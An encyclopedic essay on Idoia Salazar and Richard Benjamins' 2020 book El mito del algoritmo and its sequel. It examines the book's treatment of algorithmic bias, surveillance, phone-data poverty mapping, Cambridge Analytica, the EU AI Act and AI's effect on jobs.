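# El mito del algoritmo, Idoia Salazar and Richard Benjamins' book on fears about artificial intelligence

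## The book, its authors and its reception

*El mito del algoritmo* ("The myth of the algorithm", 2020) is a Spanish book for general readers about artificial intelligence (AI) by Richard Benjamins, a data executive with a research background, and Idoia Salazar, a journalist and university lecturer. An algorithm is a set of steps that a computer follows, but Benjamins and Salazar usually use the word for an AI program that has learned from data. They compare common fears and hopes about such programs (that they will take jobs, watch everyone, fall in love or seize control) with facts and expert opinion.

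Anaya Multimedia, the computing imprint of Grupo Anaya in Madrid, published the book in 2020 as an illustrated paperback of 327 pages, with a glossary, references and an index. Salazar and Benjamins finished writing after the pandemic had begun, since chapter 5 has a section on uses of AI against the coronavirus. ChatGPT was still two years away, so few of the first readers would have held a long conversation with a machine, and much of what they believed about AI came from films, the news and famous people. On the back cover, the publisher names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking among those who had warned of grave risks, and promises plain language and help in taking apart readers' "unfounded fears". The intended reader is clearly a worried layperson.

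### The authors

Salazar came to AI through journalism, in which she has a doctorate. She worked in research and development for the digital media of PRISA, which owns the newspaper *El País*. She teaches at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, where she leads a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics.

Salazar had already written one book against fear of machines, *La revolución de los robots* ("The robot revolution"). Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation in Madrid, introduced it as a response to fears that are understandable but often based more on prejudice than on fact. Salazar argued that AI need not take over human tasks completely. Machines would replace people in mechanical work and minor decisions, but handling the machines' data would create new work, as earlier industrial revolutions had. People and machines should continue to share harder decisions, such as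 those in medicine and law, with each making the other more efficient. She favoured a "less apocalyptic and more conciliatory" future, which she said depended on what people chose to do now.

*El mito del algoritmo* starts from much the same position and uses similar imagery. Salazar had described humanity as standing at a crossroads, and the new book's last chapter includes the heading "The great crossroads".

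Benjamins was chief AI and data strategist at the telecommunications company Telefónica, where he had founded the Big Data for Social Good area, according to *Richard Benjamins*, a profile on Telefónica's Think Big blog. He also held a doctorate in cognitive science from the University of Amsterdam, according to the same profile. Telefónica's *Richard Benjamins*, a later profile, adds that he co-founded iSOCO, an early AI start-up, in 1999, and calls him the company's former chief responsible AI officer.

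Salazar and Benjamins are founders of OdiseIA, the Spanish observatory on the social and ethical impact of AI, with Salazar as president and Benjamins as vice-president. Both had built careers on the view that AI is worth having if people govern it well, so they were hardly neutral in testing other people's fears about it. This doesn't make their facts wrong, but it is a reason to check where they put the burden of proof.

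### Cuentos and cuentas

The subtitle, *Cuentos y cuentas de la inteligencia artificial*, is a pun that English can't quite reproduce. A *cuento* is a tale, sometimes with a hint of untruth, and a *cuenta* is an account, a bill or a sum. Both words come from *contar*, which means "to tell" and "to count". In the book, a cuento is a popular fear or hope about AI, and a cuenta is the clarification that the authors set against it. The notes to LAPIPA_Studios' *Idoia Salazar · President & Founder at OdiseIA* (2022), a podcast interview, translate the phrase as "Tales and truths". "Truths" is stronger than the Spanish, since an account or a sum can be wrong.

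In *El mito del algoritmo*, Benjamins and Salazar treat each fear in roughly the same order. They open with a drawing and a quotation from someone famous, then describe the fear at its most vivid, often using a film, and ask whether it has any basis. They tend to turn to the evidence with the Spanish word *veamos* ("let's see"), as in chapters 1, 4 and 7. Examples from companies, research projects and the news follow. At intervals, an outside expert contributes a signed box of a page or two.

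In Chapter 1, Salazar and Benjamins present fears about AI without deciding whether they are justified. They begin with Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, because it would redesign itself faster and faster while slow biological evolution held people back. They then sketch a future in which autonomous machines rule, rebuild themselves and make people submit. Science fiction and the peculiarities of the technology have, in their view, fed a myth that is not necessarily false or impossible, but not necessarily true and plausible either. A page later they mention the 1999 film *Bicentennial Man* alongside news reports about autonomous weapons, and ask why machines should *not* one day make important decisions.

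That is much more cautious than the back cover, where the publisher declares the fears unfounded. But the sketch loses the reason Hawking gave for worry, which was that a system that improves itself can overtake creatures that evolve slowly. It treats self-improvement as just another detail of a film-like world, so a reader could easily conclude that the worry is only as plausible as the film.

### A worked example: chapter 4

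The fourth chapter, "Robots, 1 / Humanity, 0", is about the fear of being outdone. Its epigraph, which Benjamins and Salazar credit to Albert Einstein, is that technology has overtaken our humanity. They write that humans have always been competitive, and start with the first Olympic Games, held in Greece in 776 BC. They then turn to Nike, the goddess of victory, whose winged image has been on Olympic medals since 1928. They say the soldier who ran the 42 kilometres from Marathon to Athens in 490 BC cried out *Nike* before he died.

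The authors use this history to present competition as normal. They argue that rivalry pushes people to better themselves, and that there is nothing wrong with it as long as rivals treat one another with fellowship and empathy. They then ask what happens when the competitor is a machine meant to surpass us in intelligence and mental agility. They suggest that people feel curiosity or amazement at first, but as the gap widens in the machine's favour, they begin to fear that our own creation will overtake us, perhaps even as a species. The authors end the introduction by promising to find out whether such fears are well founded.

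This account of where the fear comes from is quite persuasive. It explains why losing to a program at chess might sting when losing to a crane at lifting doesn't. (The chess journalist Leontxo García is one of the chapter's guest contributors.) But the wording is slanted when Salazar and Benjamins say, just before they promise the test, that fear casts a haze over the technical features of a "mere computer program". "Mere" plays down a program that can still win, and they have undertaken to examine whether it will keep winning, and at what.

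The headings then run from "More intelligent, faster and stronger" through "Is it necessary to compete with machines?" and "Symbiosis" to "Humans, 1 – Robots, 1". Under the last heading, Salazar and Benjamins write that people and AI already collaborate, and they support this with short entries on education, commerce, finance and journalism. Most of the entries describe a named company or product in a few lines. None of the entries has a reference number, although the authors number their sources elsewhere, up to at least 167.

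The entries are decent evidence that people and machines can work side by side, but much weaker evidence about the fear that opened the chapter. Someone who worries that AI will overtake human abilities can accept every entry, since a tool that helps a journalist this year might later write better than the journalist. By the end, Salazar and Benjamins have changed the question from who wins to whether there needs to be a contest at all. That may well be the better question, but they promised to answer the first one, and calling it a draw in a heading doesn't settle it.

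### Chapters and contributors

The eight chapters are "Lying machines", "A transparent world", "War of the machines", "Robots, 1 / Humanity, 0", "Data and AI, to the rescue!", "Fired by a robot", "My girlfriend/boyfriend is a robot" and "The day the technological singularity arrived". The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer follow or control it. An epilogue contains a story by the authors about a superintelligence named Sybil.

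Most of these titles state a fear, usually playfully. Chapter 5 is the exception because it starts from a hope. It is also the longest chapter, at 48 pages, nearly twice the length of the chapter on jobs. It covers epidemics, natural disasters and famine, subjects close to what Benjamins worked on professionally. One example is a study in which the World Bank and Telefónica's research arm used mobile phone data to estimate poverty across Guatemala.

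The authors list 25 contributors. Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher whom the publisher identifies with the European research network ELLIS, wrote the prologue. The other 24 appear in the chapters, two to five in each. They include Ramón López de Mántaras of the AI institute of Spain's national research council, Stefaan Verhulst of New York University, Patrick Vinck of Harvard, Bernhardt Trout of MIT and Jacques Bughin of the McKinsey Global Institute. Emmanuel Letouzé, the director of Data-Pop Alliance, wrote a text box on AI as an amplifier of human intention and drew illustrations for the chapter openings.

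These boxes are the method's strongest check on the authors, because each contributor signs their own opinion, which need not agree with the surrounding chapter. Claudio Feijoo, the Asia director of the Technical University of Madrid, uses his to describe daily life under facial recognition in Chinese cities, where he finds as much control and surveillance as efficiency and personalisation.

The panel isn't wholly independent, however. Chema Alonso worked at Telefónica, as Benjamins did, and Ángel Gómez de Ágreda, who contributed to the chapter on war, was running OdiseIA's defence area by 2021. The boxes are also only a page or two long, which leaves little room for the evidence behind a specialist's view, and readers can't always tell how many other specialists share it.

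### Reception

General web searches turn up no substantial independent review of *El mito del algoritmo*. Barnes & Noble's promotional description of the e-book gives more space to philosophy than the printed back cover does, mentioning the existence of the soul and the idea that machines might have rights or even freedom of action. LAPIPA_Studios published a 43-minute interview with Salazar in June 2022, and the notes list the book among her four titles. Telefónica likewise lists it among Benjamins' works. Both mentions are biographical and do not assess the book's argument. In Colombia, the library of the college Unicomfacauca has a copy on its open shelves.

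### The sequel

Benjamins and Salazar followed the book a year later with *El algoritmo y yo* ("The algorithm and I"), also from Anaya Multimedia. CEU San Pablo's record, Salazar García (2021), dates it to 23 September 2021 and lists 368 pages. The record names only Salazar, under her full surname, but the publisher credits both authors on the back cover. The research portal of Madrid's Carlos III University also gives the year as 2021, in its entry for a contributor's chapter.

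The subtitle has another pun, calling the book a *GuIA* (Spanish for "guide", with the Spanish initials for AI in capitals) to "coexistence between human and artificial beings". The authors arrange the book as a week. Monday covers artificial companions and colleagues, Tuesday health, Wednesday education, Thursday unsolved problems such as liability, war and regulation, Friday shopping, Saturday travel and Sunday leisure. Each day ends with a quick guide to living with the technology. The number of guest contributors has grown to 38, of whom only three (Feijoo, Gómez de Ágreda and the jurist Jesús Avezuela) had also written for the earlier book.

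The authors had previously asked whether a fear was justified, but now they mostly take AI's presence for granted and give instructions. Some of these are useful. On recommendation systems, for example, they explain that what a user can do depends on how the system works. If it suggests films similar to those already watched, the user can train it early on by watching plenty of films they like. If it relies on a personal profile, they can fill in the profile by hand and rate what it offers. Collaborative filtering recommends what other people with the same purchases or viewing went on to choose, and the authors admit that an individual can't do much in that case.

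The health chapter has an even better lesson, about the two ways a diagnostic algorithm can be wrong. A false positive is a diagnosis of an illness the patient doesn't have, and a false negative is a missed illness. Data scientists usually try to keep both low together, which, Salazar and Benjamins point out, makes sense only if both do the same amount of harm. With COVID-19, a false positive only confines a household unnecessarily, while a false negative leaves an infected person free to pass the virus to many others, so avoiding false negatives matters much more. Weighing these harms is a cuenta in the most literal sense, and it gives a patient something to ask a doctor about.

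El mito del algoritmo ends with seven recommendations and a "Hippocratic oath" for the good use of AI. Salazar and Benjamins tell readers to keep practising making their own decisions, and predict "gyms of the mind" for people who have handed over too many of them. They also want developers to replace "I can" with "Should I?", a contrast used as a heading in the earlier book's chapter on war. Their most debatable point is that final responsibility will always lie with the person who follows an algorithm's recommendation, "at least for now", because the recommendation is only an option. That is reasonable for a film suggestion but much harder to accept for a patient, who may have no means of checking what the system concluded. The authors partly concede this in the health chapter, where they warn that deep-learning systems are difficult for people to understand.

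On the back cover, the publisher urges readers to become aware of how far they follow AI's suggestions and warns that otherwise "tomorrow will be too late". This is an odd warning for the sequel to a book against needless alarm. The sequel again ends with a story, this time in two parts, "Sophie" and "Michael".

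## Bias, surveillance and the uses of data

Three chapters of *El mito del algoritmo* are about systems that run on personal data. Chapters 1 and 2 deal mostly with the harm these systems can do to people, and chapter 5 with their benefits. The techniques overlap a good deal. For example, estimating a voter's personality from Facebook likes works in much the same way as estimating a district's income from phone calls, yet Benjamins and Salazar warn against the first and recommend the second. The purposes differ, but the accuracy of the estimates also matters.

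### Algorithmic bias

Algorithmic bias is systematic error in an automated system that disadvantages one group of people. Many systems learn it from the examples they are trained on. A company might train a hiring program on old applications and the recruiters' decisions, so that it finds the features associated with acceptance. Those decisions are its only measure of a good candidate, so if the recruiters favoured men, the program will score men higher.

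In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had trained an experimental program for rating job applicants on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and that the program marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Engineers corrected for particular words but couldn't be sure the program wouldn't use others in the same way, and Amazon gave up the project. Salazar later wrote in *Los sesgos y la manipulación lideran el lado oscuro de la IA*, an article for Telos, the magazine of Telefónica's foundation, that the program seemed to accept only young white men. The Reuters report was about sex bias, so her references to race and age look like embellishment.

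A year before the book, Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra (2019) explained in *Responsible AI by Design in Practice* that deleting the column for sex can fail to remove bias. Other columns, which they call proxy features, may carry the same information.

Suppose a firm once had 200 equally good applicants, 100 men and 100 women, and hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. It deletes the sex column from its records, but the CVs also show that 80 of the men and 20 of the women belonged to a football club. The recruiters ignored club membership, but because most members were men, 54 of the 100 members were hired (48 men and 6 women), against 36 of the 100 others (12 men and 24 women). A program trained on these records will give a club member a 54% chance of being hired and anyone else 36%. If 200 similar people apply and the firm interviews everyone above 50%, it will interview 80 men and 20 women.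 That is a ratio of four to one in favour of men, up from two to one under the recruiters.

Defining an unbiased program is also hard. Benjamins and colleagues describe three tests of fairness between groups. "Independence" requires the program to approve the same share of each group. "Separation" requires suitable people to have the same chance of approval in every group, and likewise for unsuitable people. "Sufficiency" requires approvals to be equally reliable in every group. They point out that no program can pass all three tests at once, except in special cases. If one group of borrowers repays loans more often than another, even a perfect predictor will approve the groups at different rates. A bank that forces the rates to be equal must turn away good payers in one group or lend to bad payers in the other. Even with cleaner data, someone has to choose which kind of unfairness to accept.

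Chapter 1 has sections headed "Fair and well-explained decisions" and "In search of an ethical algorithm". The headings don't show what the book concludes, but Salazar and Benjamins' other writing from around that time shows where they stood. Salazar relied largely on careful engineers. In an article for Fundación Pablo VI on the launch of OdiseIA, she wrote that whoever designs a system should check its data for biases that could harm someone, either with other programs or by eye, and that the final decision therefore remains with people. Checking the data is sensible, but it doesn't follow that people make the final decision. An engineer who checks the data in January isn't there when the program rejects an applicant in June. And in the football example, checking would find no mistake, because the data accurately record what the recruiters did.

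Benjamins had a more detailed answer. *Artificial Intelligence* (Benjamins, 2020), a talk subtitled "blessing or curse?", presented the technology's risks as ones that people could keep small if they took care. *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI* (Benjamins, 2020) explained how Telefónica tried to do so. The company published principles, trained its staff and made anyone who designed or bought an AI system fill in a questionnaire. It also used software to look for bias and for proxy variables. One such tool, Luca Ethics, measures the bias in an existing program and then sets a separate pass mark for each group, so that suitable people in every group have the same chance of being accepted. This requires data on who belongs to which group, which a cautious firm would delete.

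Enforcement is the weak point. Benjamins and colleagues argued in 2019 that self-control works better at the start than control by committees, partly because committees slow down new products. By 2020, a Telefónica employee with a doubt could take it to a "Responsible AI Champion", then to a panel of experts and finally to the Responsible Business Office. All these steps are inside the company, and neither paper gives figures for how often the process changed or stopped a product. Benjamins left legal liability, malicious use and the effect on jobs to governments.

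### Explaining a decision

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system reached a decision. Benjamins and colleagues contrast programs a person can read directly, such as a small decision tree, with deep-learning systems, which offer no explanation a human could follow. The more complex program may be more accurate, so a company often has to balance explainability against accuracy.

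Some partial remedies exist. Software can highlight the pixels that led an image program to label a picture "cat", and if those pixels aren't on the cat, nobody should trust the program, however well it scores. Engineers can also train a simple decision tree to imitate the complex program's answers and then read the tree, but it may reach those answers in a different way from the original program.

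Benjamins and colleagues admit that researchers have no agreed standard for what an explanation is, and that most methods can explain a decision only in terms of the columns in the data. So in the football example, a rejected woman could be told, truthfully, that she was rejected because she hadn't belonged to a club, without learning why that counted against her.

Without an explanation, outsiders also struggle to tell a biased decision from a puzzling one. Salazar's *Telos* article cites the Apple Card, whose credit program, run by Goldman Sachs, was accused in 2019 of giving women much lower credit limits than men with the same finances. She presents the discrimination as established, but New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

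### Cambridge Analytica and the Obama campaign

Chapter 2 includes a short history of false news. Benjamins and Salazar write that people first produced it for advertising money, because lurid or alarming headlines drew more clicks. Facebook responded by measuring how soon readers returned after clicking. In their account, false news became a danger with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked with Facebook data, because social networks could deliver false stories to the people most inclined to agree with them. The company used the data to build detailed psychological profiles, which made manipulation possible. They add that any organisation can now do the same with big data and machine learning.

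El mito del algoritmo also asks whether the outrage was consistent, since many people admired Barack Obama's use of Facebook in 2012 and many called Donald Trump's use of it in 2016 manipulation. According to the book, Obama's volunteers could sign in to the campaign's website through Facebook, which gave the campaign their place of residence, date of birth, interests and network of friends. The campaign combined this with its voter data to build a database of tens of millions of Americans, predicted which kinds of people would respond to which messages, and reached them through Facebook's advertising platform. The book stresses that the campaign kept to Facebook's terms throughout.

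That may be so, but the friends hadn't volunteered for anything. Cambridge Analytica's data was collected in a similar way. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO (2020), traced it to a personality quiz by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 people used the app, which also collected data on their friends. Facebook estimated that this covered up to 87 million people in all. Kogan's company then supplied data on some 30 million American voters to SCL, the group behind Cambridge Analytica. Obama's volunteers at least knew they were dealing with a political campaign, while people taking a personality quiz had no reason to suspect that they were.

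Snopes rated as false the claim that Obama's campaigns had used the same tactics as Cambridge Analytica. PolitiFact's *Comparing Facebook data use by Obama, Cambridge Analytica* (Tobias, 2018) rated as "half-true" the looser claim that the media had praised under Obama what they treated as a scandal under Trump. These ratings are compatible, since journalists could have been too easy on Obama even if Cambridge Analytica behaved worse.

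The ICO cast doubt on how well the profiles worked. It reported to Parliament in October 2020, so Benjamins and Salazar may not have seen its findings before the book went to press. It found that SCL had mostly used common, freely available software. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to build them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The company had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans, which seemed exaggerated to the ICO, and its own staff worried about the gap between its public claims and its work. SCL sorted voters into clusters for possible advertising, but the ICO couldn't establish whether any particular part of a campaign had used Kogan's data. It concluded that the Brexit referendum campaign could not have used it, because the data SCL received covered American voters.

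Facebook advertising may still have mattered in 2016. *Politics in the Facebook era*, a study published by Warwick University, estimated that political advertisements on Facebook made Republican supporters between 5% and 10% more likely to vote, with no clear effect on Democrats or swing voters. The estimate is for turnout, not changes of opinion, and covers such advertising in general, not the use of psychological profiles.

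The improper collection of data is well established, but the case that the profiles let Cambridge Analytica manipulate voters rests largely on the company's own claims. Benjamins and Salazar therefore repeated an exaggerated fear in a book meant to counter such fears. Their broader worry is harder to dismiss, because newer systems can write a different message for every voter, and the weakness of one company's models in 2016 is little evidence of what these systems can do. In her later article, Salazar is more concerned with recommendation systems and with consumers who passively follow them.

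### Facial recognition in China

The book's most concrete account of surveillance is a box in chapter 1 signed by Claudio Feijoo, who co-directs a Spanish campus at Tongji University. On an ordinary day in a Chinese megacity, he writes, a person can see facial-recognition cameras in banks, universities, shops and transport. AI also diagnoses patients, monitors drivers for car insurance and checks the welfare of pigs, which it does much better than radio tags. New applications spread quickly because companies want revenue, the government wants "social engineering", and the two aims fit together easily. Feijoo says the government puts security, social stability and growth far above individual rights.

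He also writes that Chinese citizens have begun to object when biometric data is collected without an obvious reason, for instance in the metro and in schools. But they direct their complaints at companies, never at the government, and don't question how reliable the algorithms are or whether they discriminate against ethnic minorities. This is one observer's description, without references, but it suggests a problem that a checklist for engineers would miss, which is that a biased system is likely to stay biased if nobody can safely complain about it.

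### Poverty maps from phone records

Chapter 5 presents this kind of inference as a public good. Phone companies record the time of each call or text and the mast that carried it, but not what anyone said. Richer and poorer people tend to use their phones differently, so these records can help estimate poverty. Hernandez, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating poverty using cell phone data*, used such records to predict poverty rates in five departments of south-west Guatemala. According to *Poverty Mapping*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, they used encrypted data for August 2013, grouped by municipality, and compared the results with estimates from household surveys and a census. With a reliable model of this kind, a government could update its poverty map for a fraction of the cost of a survey.

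Benjamins and Salazar briefly describe the study as showing that phone data can estimate poverty and support predictive models. Their description omits that the estimates matched the surveys imperfectly and were better for urban poverty than for rural poverty. The weaker rural estimates are a serious problem in Guatemala, where a World Bank assessment puts chronic poverty at 57% in rural areas and 29% in urban ones.

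Guatemala's official poverty figures still come from surveys. The World Bank's *New poverty estimates* explains that the country went nine years without official estimates until a 2023 household survey supplied new ones. Phone data should have filled this kind of gap. AGN's *Presentan metodología que se utilizará en actualización de mapas de pobreza* reports that the country chose small-area estimation, a statistical method for producing local figures, for its updated poverty maps.

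*Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026) extends this work to Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. In a World Bank summary, *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, the researchers say that phone data predict lasting wealth better than they predict daily consumption or short-term income, and work best in a varied, national population. About 1,000 survey interviews are enough to train a reasonably accurate model. But the analysis leaves out people without phones, who in some places may be the poorest, and the researchers recommend using phone data to complement surveys, not replace them. The models also work less well outside the country where they were trained. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group describes one trained in Rwanda that did only slightly better than random guessing in Afghanistan.

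Telefónica, where Benjamins worked, took part in the Guatemala study through its research arm. One of the study's four authors, Enrique Frías Martínez, also contributed to chapter 5. These ties don't make the study wrong, and the World Bank published it with its limits openly stated. But researchers can usually get phone records only by agreement with the operators, so a phone company's reputation, and perhaps its business, benefits when readers think of those records as a tool against poverty. That is a good reason for the book to include the limits too, along with an example that doesn't involve Telefónica.

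### Famine and the pandemic

The chapter's next example is the Famine Action Mechanism, which the World Bank (2018), the United Nations and the Red Cross launched with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and called the first global mechanism dedicated to preventing famines. Benjamins and Salazar explain that 124 million people were in a food crisis, more than half of them in places affected by conflict. They write that the project would strengthen existing warning systems so that aid could arrive before a famine began. The organisers planned to start in five countries and eventually cover the world, according to UN-SPIDER's *Famine Action Mechanism uses data including satellite imagery*.

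Allison Namias Grossman, a political scientist, had already argued against the system in The Monkey Cage's *The World Bank is launching a new famine warning system* (2018). She pointed out that an American-funded network was already forecasting food security up to 12 months ahead, and donors were still giving too little. Governments sometimes deny a crisis to protect their reputation or block aid. She warned that extra forecasts could make things worse, since each side could pick the one that suited it.

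Events seem to have proved her right, at least as of 2020. The World Bank's *Famine Action Mechanism (FAM)*, an account from that year, says that warnings "often do not translate into consistent and early responses". It describes the statistical models as preliminary work. The more tangible results were an action plan for Somalia and some influence on a new World Bank fund for early responses. The list of partners no longer includes Microsoft, Google or Amazon.

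Benjamins and Salazar end their survey of such projects by saying that predictions need more research and that governments and institutions need to trust data and AI more. Grossman's argument suggests that they have misjudged the second need, because a government can trust a forecast completely and still have reasons not to act on it.

The book has a section of about ten pages called "Real applications in the case of the coronavirus", followed by one that asks whether people will learn in time. In a box that illustrates the contributors' thinking, Emmanuel Letouzé asks readers to imagine that a hurricane or a pandemic has trapped them in their flat. A program could use phone data to estimate the neighbourhood's population density, income and mix of ages and sexes almost in real time, which would help the authorities focus on the poorest areas or those with a higher risk of domestic violence.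 The scenario is plausible but hypothetical. It also shows how easily such help could become surveillance, because a government that can locate poor households in an emergency can also locate them afterwards.

### The EU AI Act

In her *Telos* article, Salazar explains how the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. The Act bans social scoring, treats hiring programs as high-risk, sets transparency rules for chatbots and regards spam filters as low-risk. By then Salazar trusted engineers somewhat less than before, and she wrote of growing calls for tougher regulation to back up ethics that was sometimes lax.

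The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for bias and try to correct it. For many of these systems, it also gives people significantly affected by a resulting decision the right to an explanation of the system's part in it and the main elements of the decision. Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2019, Benjamins and colleagues interpreted that duty more broadly, as applying to AI that uses personal data in general.

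As Luca Ethics illustrates, a company can't measure bias against a group without knowing who belongs to it. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act, and one change extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The other important change is a delay to the high-risk rules. Those for systems used in employment, education and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, some new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, along with transparency duties for older systems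 that generate synthetic text, images or sound.

In December 2026, a company using a hiring program like Amazon's would therefore have another year before the Act required anyone to check the program's training data for bias. Until then, applicants have to rely on existing equality and data-protection law, and on voluntary checks like the ones Benjamins helped design at Telefónica.

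## Jobs and competition with machines

Chapters 4 and 6 of *El mito del algoritmo* are about the fears that machines will outdo people and take their jobs. The headings in chapter 6, "Fired by a robot", move from defeat to cooperation, much as chapter 4 moves from a loss to a draw. Chapter 6 opens with about four pages on "The apocalypse of the working world", followed by "Learning to work with machines", "Fewer ghosts and more facts" and "Employment in the future". The last section is the longest, at around ten pages, and includes a box by Jacques Bughin of the McKinsey Global Institute.

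The headings of chapter 6 suggest its position, but not the arguments for it. Benjamins and Salazar's reasons are clearer from the end of chapter 4 and from what each has said elsewhere. Both favour augmentation, which means using AI to extend what workers can do instead of replacing them.

### The argument for augmentation

The book's argument about jobs starts from the claim that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Salazar had already made this claim to Fundación Pablo VI when speaking about *La revolución de los robots*, with an exception for mechanical work and minor decisions. In chapter 4, Benjamins and Salazar write that AI already complements the work of "some people" and makes it faster or more efficient.

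*The AI will not take our jobs, it will transform them* (Urbaneja and Jerez, 2024) reports on a talk Benjamins gave at Universidad Europea in March 2024. He said that AI could automate a quarter of current work tasks in the US and Europe, and could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs worldwide to automation. Both figures match a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs. They are less reassuring than the report's title. If AI does a quarter of the work of each of four employees, their firm can give all four new duties or keep only three of them, so jobs can disappear even if AI can't do any of them entirely.

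Salazar recommends that people and machines share complex decisions, with people keeping the judgement, but an employer who can save money by leaving the person out may not follow this advice. Benjamins came closer to a forecast, saying that people in social and creative jobs were very unlikely to lose them, that solitary work based on optimisation was at greater risk, and that physical work was harder to replace because doing so takes more investment.

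Finally, Salazar expects new tasks to appear, as she said they did in earlier industrial revolutions. Benjamins told his audience that workers would have to adapt as their companies changed. The earlier revolutions are decent evidence that economies create new work for people. But Salazar's main example, handling the machines' data, is computer work, so it may be among the easier new tasks for AI to take over.

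### Robot reporters and a teaching assistant

The most concrete support for this argument is in the short entries at the end of chapter 4. One is about Heliograf, *The Washington Post*'s reporting program, which produced about 850 articles in its first year and won the paper a prize for its coverage of the 2016 elections. Digiday's *The Washington Post's robot reporter has published 850 articles* adds that 500 of the articles were about the election. They drew more than 500,000 clicks, or roughly 1,000 each, and the *Post* wouldn't have assigned staff to most of them anyway. For the 2012 election it had published only 15% as many. Running Heliograf took about five people, and the *Post* couldn't yet measure how much time the program freed for reporters to do other work.

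In their example of the Associated Press (AP), Benjamins and Salazar understate how much automation increased output. They write that it let the news agency produce 3,700 more stories a year, almost four times as many as before. According to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*, AP went from about 300 stories per quarter to 3,700. That is about twelve times as many, or some 13,600 extra stories a year.

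The stories were brief reports on companies' quarterly earnings, which software wrote from financial data. Lou Ferrara, the AP editor in charge, said the change had freed about a fifth of staff time. Few reporters missed the work, which one had compared to "jabbing your eyes out on a daily basis". Colford, in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, AP's announcement of the project, said the aim was not to eliminate jobs. Poynter (2015), drawing on a press release from the software's supplier, reported that AP had cut no jobs as a result. AP had invested in the supplier, so neither company is a disinterested source.

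In an example from teaching, Benjamins and Salazar write that students at Georgia Tech were surprised to learn that their teaching assistant was a robot, and that it had come to answer questions with "97% certainty". Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016) explains that the program, called Jill Watson, replied directly to students if it was 97% confident in its answer. The figure was a threshold for replying, though many readers will take it to be the share of answers that were right. Measuring that share would have required checking the answers, and the result would match the threshold only if the program judged its own reliability well.

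Jill Watson answered routine questions, such as where to find an assignment. Its developers hoped it would handle 40% of all questions by the end of the year. Ashok Goel, the professor in charge, added it to a team of eight human assistants without replacing any. In *The Return of Jill Watson*, Goel reports that in tests a later version based on ChatGPT got about 75–80% of questions right when the answers were in the syllabus, and typically more than 90% when they were in a textbook.

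In all three cases output rose, or staff got help with a heavy workload, and none of the accounts mentions a dismissal, which fits augmentation. But the accounts don't show how many business reporters AP would have hired over the following years without the software, and counts of dismissals leave out vacancies that employers never advertise. These programs were also much narrower than today's systems. Software that turns financial data into an earnings report can't interview the company's chief executive, so the reporters it relieved had other work to move to.

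### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete entire freelance projects. They collected 240 projects in 23 categories of work, including projects in game development, architecture and data analysis. Most came from professionals on freelance platforms. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three evaluators judged whether the result met the brief at least as well as the professional's work and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

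In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the failures were basic, such as a video that lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the model of the same name, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This counts against the claim that machines take over tasks and not jobs, because freelancers earn their living from whole projects. It also counts against Benjamins' view that creative jobs are safe. Even in 2025, when AI agents failed at nearly every project, the few they did well were mostly creative ones, including sound effects, advertisements and logos.

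The index leaves out work with clients, such as tutoring, and work in a team, such as project management. Mazeika and colleagues point out that an AI with a perfect score might still do worse than people at such work. Most salaried jobs include some of both kinds, so the index is a better guide to the future of freelance illustrators than of office managers.

A study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports part of what Benjamins said. According to El Español's *Los empleos y habilidades más expuestos al impacto de la IA* (2026), its researchers expect tasks that need physical effort or emotional connection to withstand AI better. But they rank doctors, technicians and managers as the most exposed, whereas Salazar had expected machines to replace people mainly in mechanical work and minor decisions. This exposure means that AI is close to doing the work she wanted people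 to share with machines, though hospitals won't necessarily dismiss their doctors.

### Hiring in the United States and Spain

Recent evidence is more about people employers never hire than about the firings suggested by the title of chapter 6, "Fired by a robot". *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by two American groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. The US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring, not to layoffs.

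AI is only one possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and companies reversing their heavy hiring from the pandemic. The timing supports their caution, since April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT appeared, and few companies could have reorganised their offices around it by then. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. A more specific sign of AI's effect is that, in industries that use AI widely, entry-level jobs' share of postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed.

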